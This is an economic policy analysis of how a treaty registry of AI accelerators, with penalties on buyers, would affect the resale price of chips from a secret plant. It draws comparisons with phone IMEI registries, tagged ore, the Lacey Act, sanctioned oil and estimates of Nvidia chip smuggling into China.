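A Reuters report in The Standard is the best evidence that buyers fear penalties for holding chips. It describes Chinese technology companies keeping Nvidia hardware off their own books, even as demand and prices rose. The report relies on four anonymous industry sources and gives no figure for how many purchases the fear prevented. Some of the hardware may have gone onto other companies' books instead.

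If a large company rents from a small one, the small company takes the legal risk and charges for it in the rent. The plant can then sell to whichever owner fears the penalties least. In the earlier example, a large firm that expects to pay a $50,000 fine values an undeclared chip at $10,600. A small firm that would go bankrupt instead of paying values it at up to $34,600, and it can rent the chip to the large firm. Penalties on owners therefore lower the price much less if customers can safely rent.

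For years, export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity. BIS advised as much in 2009 and again in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As BIS tightened controls on shipments to China, chip imports rose in Southeast Asia, where companies built data centers to serve Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. Some of those chips were probably bound for China, so imports overstate how much renting replaced buying.

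The November rule was meant to close this route by requiring data centers to get a license before renting large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives data centers that already do so 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions", which would threaten their supply of new chips. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tougher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

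A data center that later starts serving such customers also needs a license. This applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule abolished the Data Center Validated End User program. That ended the program's inventory logs, so BIS now has more information about customers but less about chips.

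Some Asian data centers turned to American customers, which suggests that data centers took the threat seriously. This is weaker evidence about their customers, who may look for computing power elsewhere.

BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal under a 2023 rule, which it says covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company. It has urged violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to grant it this power. A registry treaty could avoid such disputes by stating from the start that renting out an undeclared chip is as illegal as selling one.

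It would also need a lower threshold. The American rule applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. About 760 H100s reach that threshold at their published speed. If the rule were the only restriction, 14 unconnected data centers could split the plant's 10,000 undeclared chips and rent them to Chinese companies without a license.

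## What registration and trade bans did to the prices of other goods

No undeclared chips are on the market yet, but governments have made other goods hard to sell. They have disconnected unregistered phones, held companies responsible for the origin of their ore and timber, and refused oil from countries under sanctions. Sellers of these goods have had to lower their prices, find other customers or make the goods look legal.

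### Phones that networks refuse

Every mobile phone has an IMEI, which the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *FAQs* define as a unique 15-digit number. The authority keeps a registry of these numbers, and mobile networks block phones that aren't in it. Someone who buys an unregistered phone has 60 days to pay the taxes and duties on it, according to Pakistan Observer.

Pakistani shops sell the same phone models registered and unregistered. The Express Tribune described listings that distinguish approved imports from unapproved ones, with price differences of tens of thousands of rupees for some flagship phones. ProPakistani's *Revised PTA Tax Values for Used iPhone 15 Series in Pakistan* (2026) put the price of a used, unregistered iPhone 15 at 100,000 to 130,000 rupees in April, and the tax on it at about 46,500. A registered one should therefore cost about 146,500 to 176,500 rupees,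 which would make the unregistered phone 26 to 32 percent cheaper.

The gap equals the tax because the registered price here is the unregistered price plus the tax, not a surveyed shop price. The true gap can't be much larger, or people would buy unregistered phones, pay the tax and resell them at a profit. It could be smaller, since some buyers may want a phone only for Wi-Fi and never register it. Reports of the tax also conflict. ARY News' *iPhone Tax Information for Pakistan* (2026) said January's revision cut the tax on a used iPhone 15 to 42,000 rupees, while ProPakistani gives 32,000 for the same revision.

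The tax limits the discount because paying it makes the phone legal. An undeclared chip would have no such limit, because no payment would bring it under the production cap. An amnesty could accidentally create a limit, because if owners could enroll unlisted chips for $5,000, no seller would accept a discount much larger than that.

Turkey charges a flat fee to register a phone, whatever the model. The fee was 54,258 lira ($1,212) in the spring of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye moves to shut down unregistered dual IMEI devices*. Turkey Travel Planner's *Registering Mobile Phones in Turkey* lists fees of 6,091 lira in January 2023, 45,614 in 2025 and 57,241 in 2026, the last slightly higher than Daily Sabah's figure. Travelers have 120 days after entering the country to register a phone bought abroad, and they can register only one per passport every three years (Daily Sabah, 2025).

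Some owners avoided the fee by running two phones on one registration. A phone that takes two SIM cards has two IMEIs, so they registered such a phone and then used its second IMEI in a different phone. The Turkish regulator, BTK, gave the owners of thousands of phones until May 1 to pay or lose service. That figure includes only the cases BTK found, so it is a poor guide to how many copied numbers remain in use. An owner who wants to record a second IMEI must now show that both belong to the same phone. BTK accepts either a letter from the manufacturer or importer or a set of screenshots, according to its registration guidance, *e-Devlet IMEI Kaydet Hizmeti Kapsamında Yapılan Bildirimlere İlişkin Bilgilendirme*.

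Pakistan checks IMEIs against a global list of valid numbers kept by the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (2023) presents this as a way to find counterfeits. The check should work well against invented numbers but not against numbers copied from genuine phones, because those are on the list.

A chip registry could avoid Turkey's problem with copied numbers by giving each chip one identity, tied to a key that can't leave the silicon. The enforcement used for phones would be harder to reproduce. A phone has to connect to a network to make calls, and the network checks it automatically, so the chance of discovery in the earlier price formula is close to 100 percent unless the phone has a copied number. An accelerator can run for years in a private building without contacting anyone. Only an activation lock would give the authorities the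 power that a phone company has.

### Tagged ore and the price of a tag

Tin, tantalum and tungsten from eastern Congo have helped finance armed groups there. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies listed in the United States to check whether their products contained such minerals and report what they found. It did not ban the minerals, but electronics companies began asking suppliers for proof of origin. Under the schemes that developed, workers tag sacks of ore at approved mines so that smelters can tell them from other ore.

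The Enough Project, an advocacy group that supported the law, wrote around the time of the M23 rebellion in 2012 that armed groups' profits from the three ores had fallen by 65 percent in two years, partly because of the law and the companies' new policies. Profit is the right thing to measure if the aim is to make an illegal trade less attractive, but it can fall because of a lower price, fewer sales or the loss of a mine, so we can't work out from this figure how large a discount buyers demanded for untagged ore.

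Armed groups still had income from gold. Enough Project's *Progress and Challenges on Conflict Minerals* quotes United Nations investigators who found in 2016 that gold gave armed groups their largest financial benefit and was the easiest of the region's resources to smuggle. A smuggler can carry a valuable amount of gold by hand, whereas ore has to travel by the truckload. Accelerators are more like gold in this respect, since a single one can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. But a smuggled chip is easier to identify, because it keeps its small manufacturing differences, whereas melting gold removes any trace of the mine it came from.

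Tags also have a value of their own. Tagged and untagged ore are the same material, so anyone with a spare tag can sell untagged ore as tagged. If tagged ore sells for a hypothetical $3 a kilogram more, a tag for a 50-kilogram sack is worth up to $150 to a smuggler. A mine that produces less than its tags allow can sell the spare tags, or an official can sell tags directly. Because these tags are genuine, inspecting them does not expose the fraud.

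The same logic limits the discount on undeclared chips. In the earlier example, a reachable buyer facing a 20 percent yearly chance of discovery wanted $28,800 off the price of a declared chip. If a plant can buy a dead chip's identity for $3,000 and that identity passes inspection, the plant can sell its chip as a declared one and lose only the $3,000. Heavier penalties on buyers would then mostly raise the price of stolen identities. A registry therefore lowers the resale value of an undeclared chip by the cost of a convincing identity or by the discount buyers demand for a chip without one, whichever is smaller.

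### Timber and the liability of importers

American importers faced a stricter rule for timber after May 2008, when Congress amended the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900, to ban importing, selling or buying wood taken or traded in violation of certain American or foreign laws. Importers of some products also had to declare the wood's species and the country where it was cut. No country had passed such a law before, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Lacey Act's Effectiveness in Reducing Illegal Wood Imports* (2015). The guitar maker Gibson paid $300,000 over ebony from Madagascar, but there have been few major enforcement actions.

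Customs officers can't tell by looking at lumber whether it was logged illegally, so no one has a direct count of illegal imports. In *The impacts of the Lacey Act Amendment of 2008*, Prestemon (2014), a US Forest Service economist, looked for indirect signs. He reasoned that if the law kept illegal wood out, imports from suspect countries should fall and their prices should rise. He modeled monthly imports of tropical lumber from 1989 to mid-2013, and of hardwood plywood from 1996, while allowing for the housing crash and other influences. He used Canada, which has a good reputation for legal logging, as a comparison.

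Imports fell and prices rose by double-digit percentages for lumber from Bolivia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Peru, and for plywood from Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. The changes for plywood from China, Ecuador and Taiwan were smaller and in some cases statistically insignificant. Mongabay's *High pressure* (2015) reports overall price increases of 30 to 60 percent and quantity drops of as much as 70 percent.

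This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that excluding a good makes it cheaper, because import statistics cover only wood that still entered the United States, which would be mostly wood with a plausible legal origin. They omit the wood that importers turned down and the price that the logger eventually got for it. Prestemon therefore provides evidence that liability drives suspect goods out of a market and makes the remaining goods more expensive. Whether the excluded wood sold at a discount elsewhere remains unmeasured.

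In his results, quantities fell by about twice as much as prices rose, in percentage terms. If the law reduced supply and left demand unchanged, as he assumes, the elasticity of demand was roughly 2, compared with the 0.5 that Becker and colleagues cited for illegal drugs. With a supply elasticity of 2, sellers would lose 50 cents for each dollar of a small penalty on every buyer, compared with 20 cents at the drug figure. Importers of tropical wood had good substitutes, as reachable data centers would if declared chips were plentiful. Under a tight production cap, the drug figure may fit better.

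Other researchers have questioned the size of the effect. The Union of Concerned Scientists doubted that Canadian hardwood is a fair comparison, since buyers use it differently from tropical wood, and noted that Prestemon did not consider changes in wood technology. In *The Effects of the 2008 Lacey Act Amendment on International Trade*, Bridegam, Eastin and Bare built their comparison groups from the trade data instead and found few significant differences in American imports of suspicious wood after 2008. *The long-term effects of the Lacey Act Amendment on high-risk timber species* (2025) followed two tropical hardwoods, keruing and meranti, through 2023. It found significant but complex effects on imports from Indonesia and Malaysia, which were in the expected direction and changed over time.

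The Union of Concerned Scientists made its own estimate from trade figures, rates of illegal logging and shipment records. It concluded that illegal imports had fallen by 32 to 44 percent, partly because of the law, and that $2.8 billion worth still arrived in 2013. Illegal imports fell even though high-risk countries' share of American wood imports rose from 19 to 27 percent between 2007 and 2013. About two-thirds of the reduction was in wood that came through China, mostly because Chinese factories bought more of their logs and sawn wood from safer places. High-risk countries' share of China's imports of logs and sawn wood fell from 80 percent in 2007 to 45 percent in 2013.

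Bridegam and colleagues saw signs that sellers had redirected some of the excluded wood to India, the Middle East and China's home market. Vietnam had fewer alternatives, because the United States took 55 percent of its wood furniture exports by value in 2012, and its imports of suspicious wood fell significantly. *The Effects of the 2008 Lacey Act Amendment on Chinese Companies* (2015), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, found that smaller Chinese companies were more likely to leave the American market. A seller with other customers can leave the regulated market instead of changing its behavior, so a secret chip plant would resemble Vietnam only if the registry's members made up most of the world's demand.

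The law also worked better on raw wood than on furniture. American imports of lumber and other primary products from suspicious countries fell, while imports of finished products from them rose. Bridegam and colleagues point out that a chair's origin is hard to trace because it may contain wood from several places. Computing time is hard to trace too, since a customer who rents it, or buys access to an AI model, can't tell whether undeclared chips did some of the computing.

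### Oil with few willing buyers

Oil prices are a more useful comparison for a chip registry, because traders report the price of crude that many buyers refuse. The European Union stopped buying seaborne Russian crude in December 2022. At the same time, the G7 countries imposed a price cap that barred Western companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel.

Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2024), in *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap*, calculated that by March 2023 Russia had to accept $32 a barrel less for Urals, its main export grade, than in January 2022. Nearly half of this was the cost of shipping the oil to India instead of Europe. Using a model of world supply and demand fitted to the data, they attributed the other $17 to India's bargaining power. Prices at Russia's Pacific ports, which never depended on European customers, hardly fell.

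The role of the price cap is in dispute. In IENE's *Why oil import restrictions hurt Russia more than the price cap*, Kilian and colleagues attribute the fall in Russia's oil revenue in 2023 almost entirely to the embargo. The economist Catherine Wolfram criticized their analysis, and they defended it in *Response to “Understanding the Price Cap on Russian Oil”*. If they are right, large customers' refusal to buy Russian oil reduced revenue more than the price cap's rule for shippers and insurers did. That would favor penalties on chip buyers over penalties on the companies that serve them. Penalties on service companies might work better for chips than for oil, though, because a data center cannot change landlords as easily as a tanker can change insurers.

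A discount at the port also overstates what the buyer gains. In late November 2026, Urals cost $66.20 a barrel at Russia's western ports and $93.07 delivered to India, where it was $5.60 cheaper than Brent, the international benchmark. These figures come from УНІАН's *Російською нафтою торгують з найбільшими знижками з липня* ("Russian oil trades at the largest discounts since July"). They imply a discount of about $32.50 at the port, or 33 percent, of which the Indian refiner kept less than a fifth. Most of the rest was presumably freight, and it is unclear how much of that went to Russian-linked shipping companies. A chip plant might own some of its middlemen, but it would lose money to the others in much the same way.

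Discounts grow when a major buyer leaves. In October 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, two large Russian oil producers. Most Indian refiners suspended their purchases, and the discount on Urals crude in Indian ports rose from $1–2 a barrel in August to $5–6 for December deliveries, according to Baird Maritime's *Russian Urals discounts triple in India due to US sanctions*. Prices also fell in China, which had not joined the sanctions. Neo and Cheong (2026), in *Flagship Russian crude sinks in China after Indian buyers pull back*, reported that Urals sold for about $10 below Brent in January, after premiums of about $1 the previous August. Chinese refiners no longer had to outbid Indian ones, and more than 13 million barrels of Urals were waiting on tankers.

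This qualifies the earlier conclusion that penalties on reachable buyers have no effect when out-of-reach buyers take the whole batch. That conclusion holds if several out-of-reach buyers compete for the chips. But suppose there is only one, who values a chip at $57,100, and the plant's next best offer is $10,600 from a reachable buyer. The price could settle anywhere between the two, and an even split would put it at $33,850. With the same split, a fine that drove the reachable buyer's offer to zero would lower the price to $28,550, even though that buyer was never going to get a chip. The even split is an assumption, but the Chinese oil price moved in the direction it implies.

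Iran depends even more on one country, China, which takes about 90 percent of its oil exports, as Business Standard's *Iranian crude prices slashed as more shipments exit Strait of Hormuz* reported in June 2026. Traders often relabel the cargoes as Malaysian, so officially China has bought no Iranian crude since 2022. After an interim peace deal let Iran ship more oil, sellers widened the discount from around $1 to between $2.50 and $5. American sanctions on an arm of one Chinese refiner had also made other buyers wary.

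The discounts have reduced Russia's income, but its oil exports averaged 3.65 million barrels a day in 2026, the highest for any year since the invasion of Ukraine. Once a company has drilled a well, it gains by pumping at any price above its running costs. A chip plant can instead use its machines to make phone chips, so a discount of a third might reduce secret accelerator production more than it reduced Russian exports. However, the margin on an accelerator is so large that the plant in the earlier example would still make a good profit.

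### Why banned oil is cheap and banned chips are expensive

Smuggled Nvidia chips cost more in China than legal ones do elsewhere, while sanctioned oil usually costs less than other oil. Sanctions on Russia left it with fewer customers, who could still buy oil from Iraq or Saudi Arabia and so would take Russian oil only if it was cheaper. American export controls instead left Chinese companies with fewer suppliers. A Chinese company that can't legally buy a B300 can't get one at the ordinary market price, and it has to outbid other companies in the same position.

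If this explanation is correct, sanctioned oil should become expensive when other oil runs short. The test came at the end of February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes on Iran led to the near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The following Tuesday, Urals still traded about $12 below Brent in India, the same as the week before, and Rigzone's *Russian Oil Remains Cheap* wrote of "a shrinking pool of buyers". By the end of that week, traders in India were asking $4 to $5 more than Brent for Urals, its first premium there, according to Business Standard's *Russian Urals crude price tops Brent in India* (2026). In China, Iranian oil went from $10 below Brent before the war to $1.50 to $2 above it in April, according to Business Standard's *China's independent refiners buy Iran oil at premiums to Brent* (2026).

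The test is imperfect because Washington had also allowed Indian refiners to buy Russian oil and had suspended sanctions on Iranian oil already at sea, and either measure alone would have raised prices. But prices afterward kept changing with the supply of other oil. In early July, when Middle Eastern crude was plentiful, Urals sold in India for more than $10 below Brent. The discount shrank to $1 to $2 later that month as fighting resumed, according to Baird Maritime's *Russian crude oil discounts fall in India on supply fears*. By August, sellers were asking for a premium of up to $1, according to MarineLink's *Strong Demand in India Flips Russian Urals to Premium* (2026), but the discount returned in November.

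Even in the same month, the price of Urals crude depends on the buyer. Коммерсантъ's *Конкуренция разогнала дисконты* (2026) ("Competition has driven up the discounts") reported prices of $94.38 a barrel for December delivery to India and $114.69 for delivery to the Chinese province of Shandong, though shipping to China cost only about $4 more. An analyst told the newspaper that Chinese refiners were hurrying to use import quotas that expired at the end of the year.

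An undeclared chip could be priced like banned oil or like a banned chip, depending on what else the buyer can get. The table shows how this applies to each kind of buyer, though the last three rows are inferences.

| Good and buyer | Legal alternative | Who has to compete | Likely price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian oil in India, just before the Iran war | Plenty of other oil | Sellers | Below the legal price |
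| Russian oil in India, after Hormuz closed | Little other oil | Buyers | Above the legal price |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips in China | Few legal imports | Buyers | Above the legal price |
| Undeclared chip, reachable buyer | Declared chips, unless the quota has run out | Sellers | Below the legal price |
| Undeclared chip, several out-of-reach buyers barred from declared chips | Homemade chips or rented computing | Buyers | Possibly above the legal price |
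| Undeclared chip, out-of-reach buyers allowed to buy declared chips | Declared chips | Sellers | Below the legal price |

A registry treaty could therefore lower the price of undeclared chips by letting non-members buy declared ones. In the earlier example, an out-of-reach buyer with no alternative would pay up to $57,100. If that buyer could get a declared chip for $31,250, an undeclared one would be worth at most about $25,000, because it comes without the manufacturer's support. The plant would lose more than half its revenue per chip with no new inspections or fines. But governments that want to deny accelerators to a weapons program or a rival AI project would have to sell to that buyer, and every declared chip sold abroad would come out of the quota for their own data centers.

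## Buyers the registry cannot reach

The United States has already offered legal chips to buyers it cannot inspect. Its rule of January 2026 allowed exports of the H200 to China, but Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had bought none by mid-May because their government wouldn't let them. Beijing wanted to protect domestic chipmakers. It also didn't want to depend on a supply that could stop at any time, after Washington had banned an earlier chip, the H20, and allowed it again a few months later. Selling declared chips to non-members will therefore lower the price of undeclared ones only if the non-members' governments allow the purchases.

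Most of the evidence about buyers the registry cannot reach comes from China under American export controls. If China joined a production cap and enforced the registry, fewer buyers would remain out of reach, and most of them would have less money.

### Who buys restricted chips in China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China. Sellers can therefore advertise, and journalists can count them. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Brokers handle the larger deals. One who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance maker. The order was so big that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation.

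C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry. Companies without credentials supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. The average price was about $30,000 a chip, close to the ordinary price of an H100 in 2025, although some of the chips may have been other models.

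At least one lender has accepted restricted hardware as collateral. Bloomberg saw documents in which a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, the type used in B300 servers, secured a loan of 96 million yuan while in a Shanghai data center, according to GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США* ("Banned Nvidia Blackwell servers found in China despite US export restrictions"). In a member state, a lender that looked up the serial numbers of undeclared chips would find no entry and would probably refuse the loan.

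Large technology companies that fear American sanctions can rent undeclared accelerators from smaller owners. Electricity is unlikely to limit any of these buyers, since China generates more than twice as much as the United States, according to Brookings.

### How many smuggled chips reach China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That median estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch AI also estimates that 280,000 physical chips were smuggled in 2025 (range 110,000 to 751,000), up from 169,000 in 2024. A secret plant's 10,000 undeclared chips would have added less than 4 percent to the 2025 estimate.

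Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from a legal supply chain and then resold in China. Epoch AI therefore modeled diversion and resale separately, and the two models should in theory give about the same estimate.

The diversion model starts with public allegations in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 percent of that computing capacity. Prosecutors say that Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. Smaller cases hardly affect the total. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes one in which a fake real estate company in Tampa allegedly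 helped send 400 A100s to China. Epoch AI counts them as only 126 H100-equivalents because the A100 is older and slower.

Epoch AI then discounts the allegations, since courts have yet to rule on many of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment, for example, explicitly puts only $510 million of the servers there. Finally, Epoch AI divides what is left by the share of smuggling that becomes public. Its central guess for this share is about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expects investigators to uncover more than they would in some other illegal trades, because catching one repeat smuggler exposes earlier shipments. The model's median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

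The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. Before any discounts, 282,000 reported H100-equivalents would imply a total of 2.8 million at a 10 percent detection rate and about 350,000 at 80 percent.

The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each usually selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the H20 ban was in force, because the Financial Times found one company that had sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch AI's central guess is that visible middlemen handle about 82 percent of the trade, so the model also adds chips that buyers import without one. For example, 75 sellers with 2,000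 chips each would sell 150,000 a year, and adding the other imports brings the total to about 183,000. The model's median through 2025 is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averaged the two models to get its final estimate, giving more weight to the diversion model. Averaging narrows the range, which makes sense if the two models' errors are independent. They may not be, because both models depend on what journalists and prosecutors found, and some chips probably appear in both. The true uncertainty may therefore be wider than the published range. An earlier CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 is similar, but it offers only limited support because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

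C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly. Besides the university purchases, it identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That is far less than the billions of dollars in Epoch AI's cases, and C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low. Its findings are more useful for showing the routes than for estimating the total.

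### What Chinese buyers pay

The prices for a server with eight B300s come from news reports. The figures for late 2025 and April 2026 are from Reuters, as carried by The Standard. The June price is from the Financial Times, as reported in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The American price is from the same newspaper, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The November quotes are from Hindustan Times. The December figures are from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which summarizes a South China Morning Post report. The multiples are calculated from these prices.

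| Date | Price in China | Reported American price | Chinese price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan | $500,000 | 1.1–1.2 |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | Nearly $400,000 | 2.8 |
| November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $550,000 | 5.5–6.2 |
| Early December 2026 | About 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000–$1.2 million | 2.5–3.9 |

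The American prices are inconsistent, perhaps because the reports cover different versions of the server. The last row suggests that legal servers also became much more expensive in 2026, and Tom's Hardware mentions rising memory prices as one cause. In yuan, the Chinese price rose 5.5-fold in about a year. Relative to the American price, it rose only about 2- to 3.5-fold, which is a better measure of how much harder it became to get a server into China.

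The November prices are only asking prices. Hindustan Times reported that the listings were unverified, and people familiar with the trade warned that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers. The December figure comes from three resellers, but it doesn't show that anyone paid that price. A reseller in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" through his channels.

Rents also give reason to doubt these quotes. Freedom Bunker calculated that $3 million would rent a B300 server in the United States continuously for about six years. In China, the highest rent Reuters reported in April was 190,000 yuan a month. At that rent, before electricity and other costs, a server would take more than three years to earn back April's price of 7 million yuan and almost ten years to earn back December's 22 million. Chinese rents have risen since April, but they would have to reach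 about three times April's level for a server bought at the December price to be as good an investment as one bought at April's. The remaining buyers may value the chips for something other than rental income, or there may be very few of them.

The April and June prices are therefore a safer guide to what Chinese buyers will pay. They come to roughly $125,000 to $140,000 per B300, including its share of the rest of the server. A secret plant would get less, because it makes only the accelerator and someone else has to build the server.

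Older chips have become more expensive too. Tom's Hardware reported that the price of a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in June. So a secret plant that could make only an old design would still find buyers.

Chinese buyers haven't always paid more than Americans. In 2024, Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Tom's Hardware attributes the discount to plentiful smuggled chips. Some of the A100s had probably arrived legally, since the United States did not restrict them until 2022. Wherever the chips came from, the low rents show that buyers whom inspectors can't reach don't necessarily pay high prices. Chinese customers paid more in 2026 because chips had become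 scarce.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia has bought accelerators in large numbers. TechSpot, citing Bloomberg, reports that an Indian pharmaceutical company exported 1,111 Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to two Russian trading companies between April and August 2024. Records for 998 of them list Nvidia H100s. If each server had eight accelerators, as is usual, Russia received almost 8,900 in five months, nearly as many as the secret plant's whole batch.

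The servers' average price was $260,000, or $32,500 per accelerator, almost the same as the H100 price that Scher and colleagues gave for 2025. If the Russian companies paid that, they paid little markup. The exports were legal under Indian rules, and Nover notes in *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* that American sanctions don't bind India, so it was unclear what Washington could do about them. With a legal route through India, Russian buyers had little reason to pay a smuggler's premium. Undeclared chips would have to compete with chips sold through any such route, unless India joined the registry and closed it.

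The listed buyers were traders, so it is unclear who used these servers. Most other evidence of American chips in Russia concerns cheaper parts. Gerut cites a Ukrainian government analysis that found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 percent of them American in origin. Such components include microcontrollers and other everyday chips. Their presence shows that Russia can get goods past sanctions, but not how much it would pay for accelerators.

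The evidence for Iran is much thinner. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that a Shenzhen vendor said Russians and Iranians buy Nvidia chips from him. He gave no quantities from which to estimate demand, and sellers have reason to exaggerate how many customers they have. Iran can pay for some chips with oil income, even though it sells the oil at a discount.

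North Korea would be beyond the reach of almost any inspector, but a purchase there would probably be small. At $57,100 each, the price in the earlier example, 1,000 chips would cost $57 million and need about 1 megawatt of power. A determined government could probably afford that, but 10,000 chips would cost $571 million and need ten times the power. Sanctioned states may therefore matter less as buyers of a whole batch than as extra bidders that keep one large customer from dictating the price.

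### Private buyers who need secrecy

Some private operators in member states would value a chip more because it is undeclared. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, prohibits large training runs, and a developer planning one would want to hide its chips from inspectors. A declared chip would be cheaper to maintain, but its registry entry would lead inspectors to the site.

An operator with 1,000 undeclared chips could probably stay hidden, but it would need tens of millions of dollars and technical staff who keep quiet, which rules out most small firms.

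Export-control cases provide little information about these buyers because most of the alleged customers are in China. The Megaspeed figures do show how many chips a private company can leave unaccounted for. Nvidia did not locate about 50,000 of its chips, which may be in China, in storage or at sites it didn't check.

### Governments that keep the chips

A lower resale value can't deter a government that orders a secret production run for its own use. If u is what each chip is worth to that government, u replaces the resale price in the earlier condition for profitable cheating:

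n(u − c) > pF

where n, c, p and F are again the number of chips, the cost of each, the chance of detection and the penalty. Fines on buyers no longer affect the decision.

A registry could even increase u. If a government can buy declared chips for $31,250, making its own for $6,250 saves it $25,000 a chip. If it can't buy declared chips and smugglers charge $125,000, each homemade chip saves it almost $119,000.

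Restrictions seem to have encouraged open chip production in China. According to Brookings, after the United States cut off Huawei's access to American technology in 2019, the company developed its own chips and in 2023 released a phone with a processor made in China. China might have built up its chip industry anyway, so the controls aren't the only possible explanation.

A government that controls a chip plant can order it to make chips without activation locks. Other countries could still refuse to supply memory or chipmaking machines, and plant inspections work whether or not the chips are for sale.

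A company with both a chip plant and data centers could also keep its undeclared chips. It would be easier to deter than a government, because member states could fine it or cut off its supplies. But it would need no middlemen, because it would sell only computing time or AI services.

### How catching smugglers can help a secret plant

A registry should be better at stopping smugglers than at stopping a secret chip plant, because a chip that was never registered can't show up as missing. If the registry drives most smugglers out of business, the plant loses its main competitors for buyers the registry cannot reach, so it can charge those buyers more.

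Smugglers also have to obtain their chips from a legitimate seller. In a case Gerut describes, three men allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 and claimed the customers were in Thailand. One company's compliance controls stopped the deal, and an order for another 500 servers also failed. A secret plant already has the chips, so it doesn't need to get them from a legitimate seller.

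How far the price would rise depends on demand. If a share k of the supply is left, and the elasticity of demand e stays constant, the price is multiplied by

k^(−1/e)

If the registry halved the 2025 flow of 280,000 smuggled chips and nothing else changed, the price would rise by 41 percent with a demand elasticity of 2, which fits buyers who have good substitutes. It would quadruple with an elasticity of 0.5, the figure for illegal drugs. In the earlier example, a buyer the registry cannot reach would then pay about $80,800 or $228,400 for a chip instead of $57,100, because scarcer chips also rent for more.

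Adding the plant's own 10,000 chips to the remaining 140,000 would lower the price by only 3 to 13 percent. These figures are based on a separate market for smuggled chips, with all models counted as equal. The higher price is an extreme case, since buyers would turn to other chips long before the price quadrupled.

Events in 2026 fit this pattern, but they don't isolate the cause. Chinese prices rose during the investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia that followed the Supermicro charges, but demand was also growing. The American rule on remote access in November allows a clearer comparison. Rents for B300s in China rose by almost 10 percent from mid-November, according to 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* ("US cuts off AI computing; Nvidia servers said to reach $3 million on China's black market"). American rents had meanwhile fallen, and sellers outside China were offering thousands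 of B300s that data centers had planned to rent to Chinese companies.

The same rule thus made chips scarcer for buyers in China and easier to get elsewhere. But the Chinese figure comes from a single reseller, and the rule can't explain most of the increase in server prices, because Tom's Hardware was already reporting $2.8 million on November 9, a week before BIS announced the rule.

A wider price gap also attracts new smugglers. At the December prices, someone who bought a server abroad for $1.2 million and delivered it to China could gross $1.8 million. Data center owners with unsold B300s might be tempted to do this, though a registry would make them explain where their servers had gone. The plant's managers would not have to, because they would have no entries in the registry.

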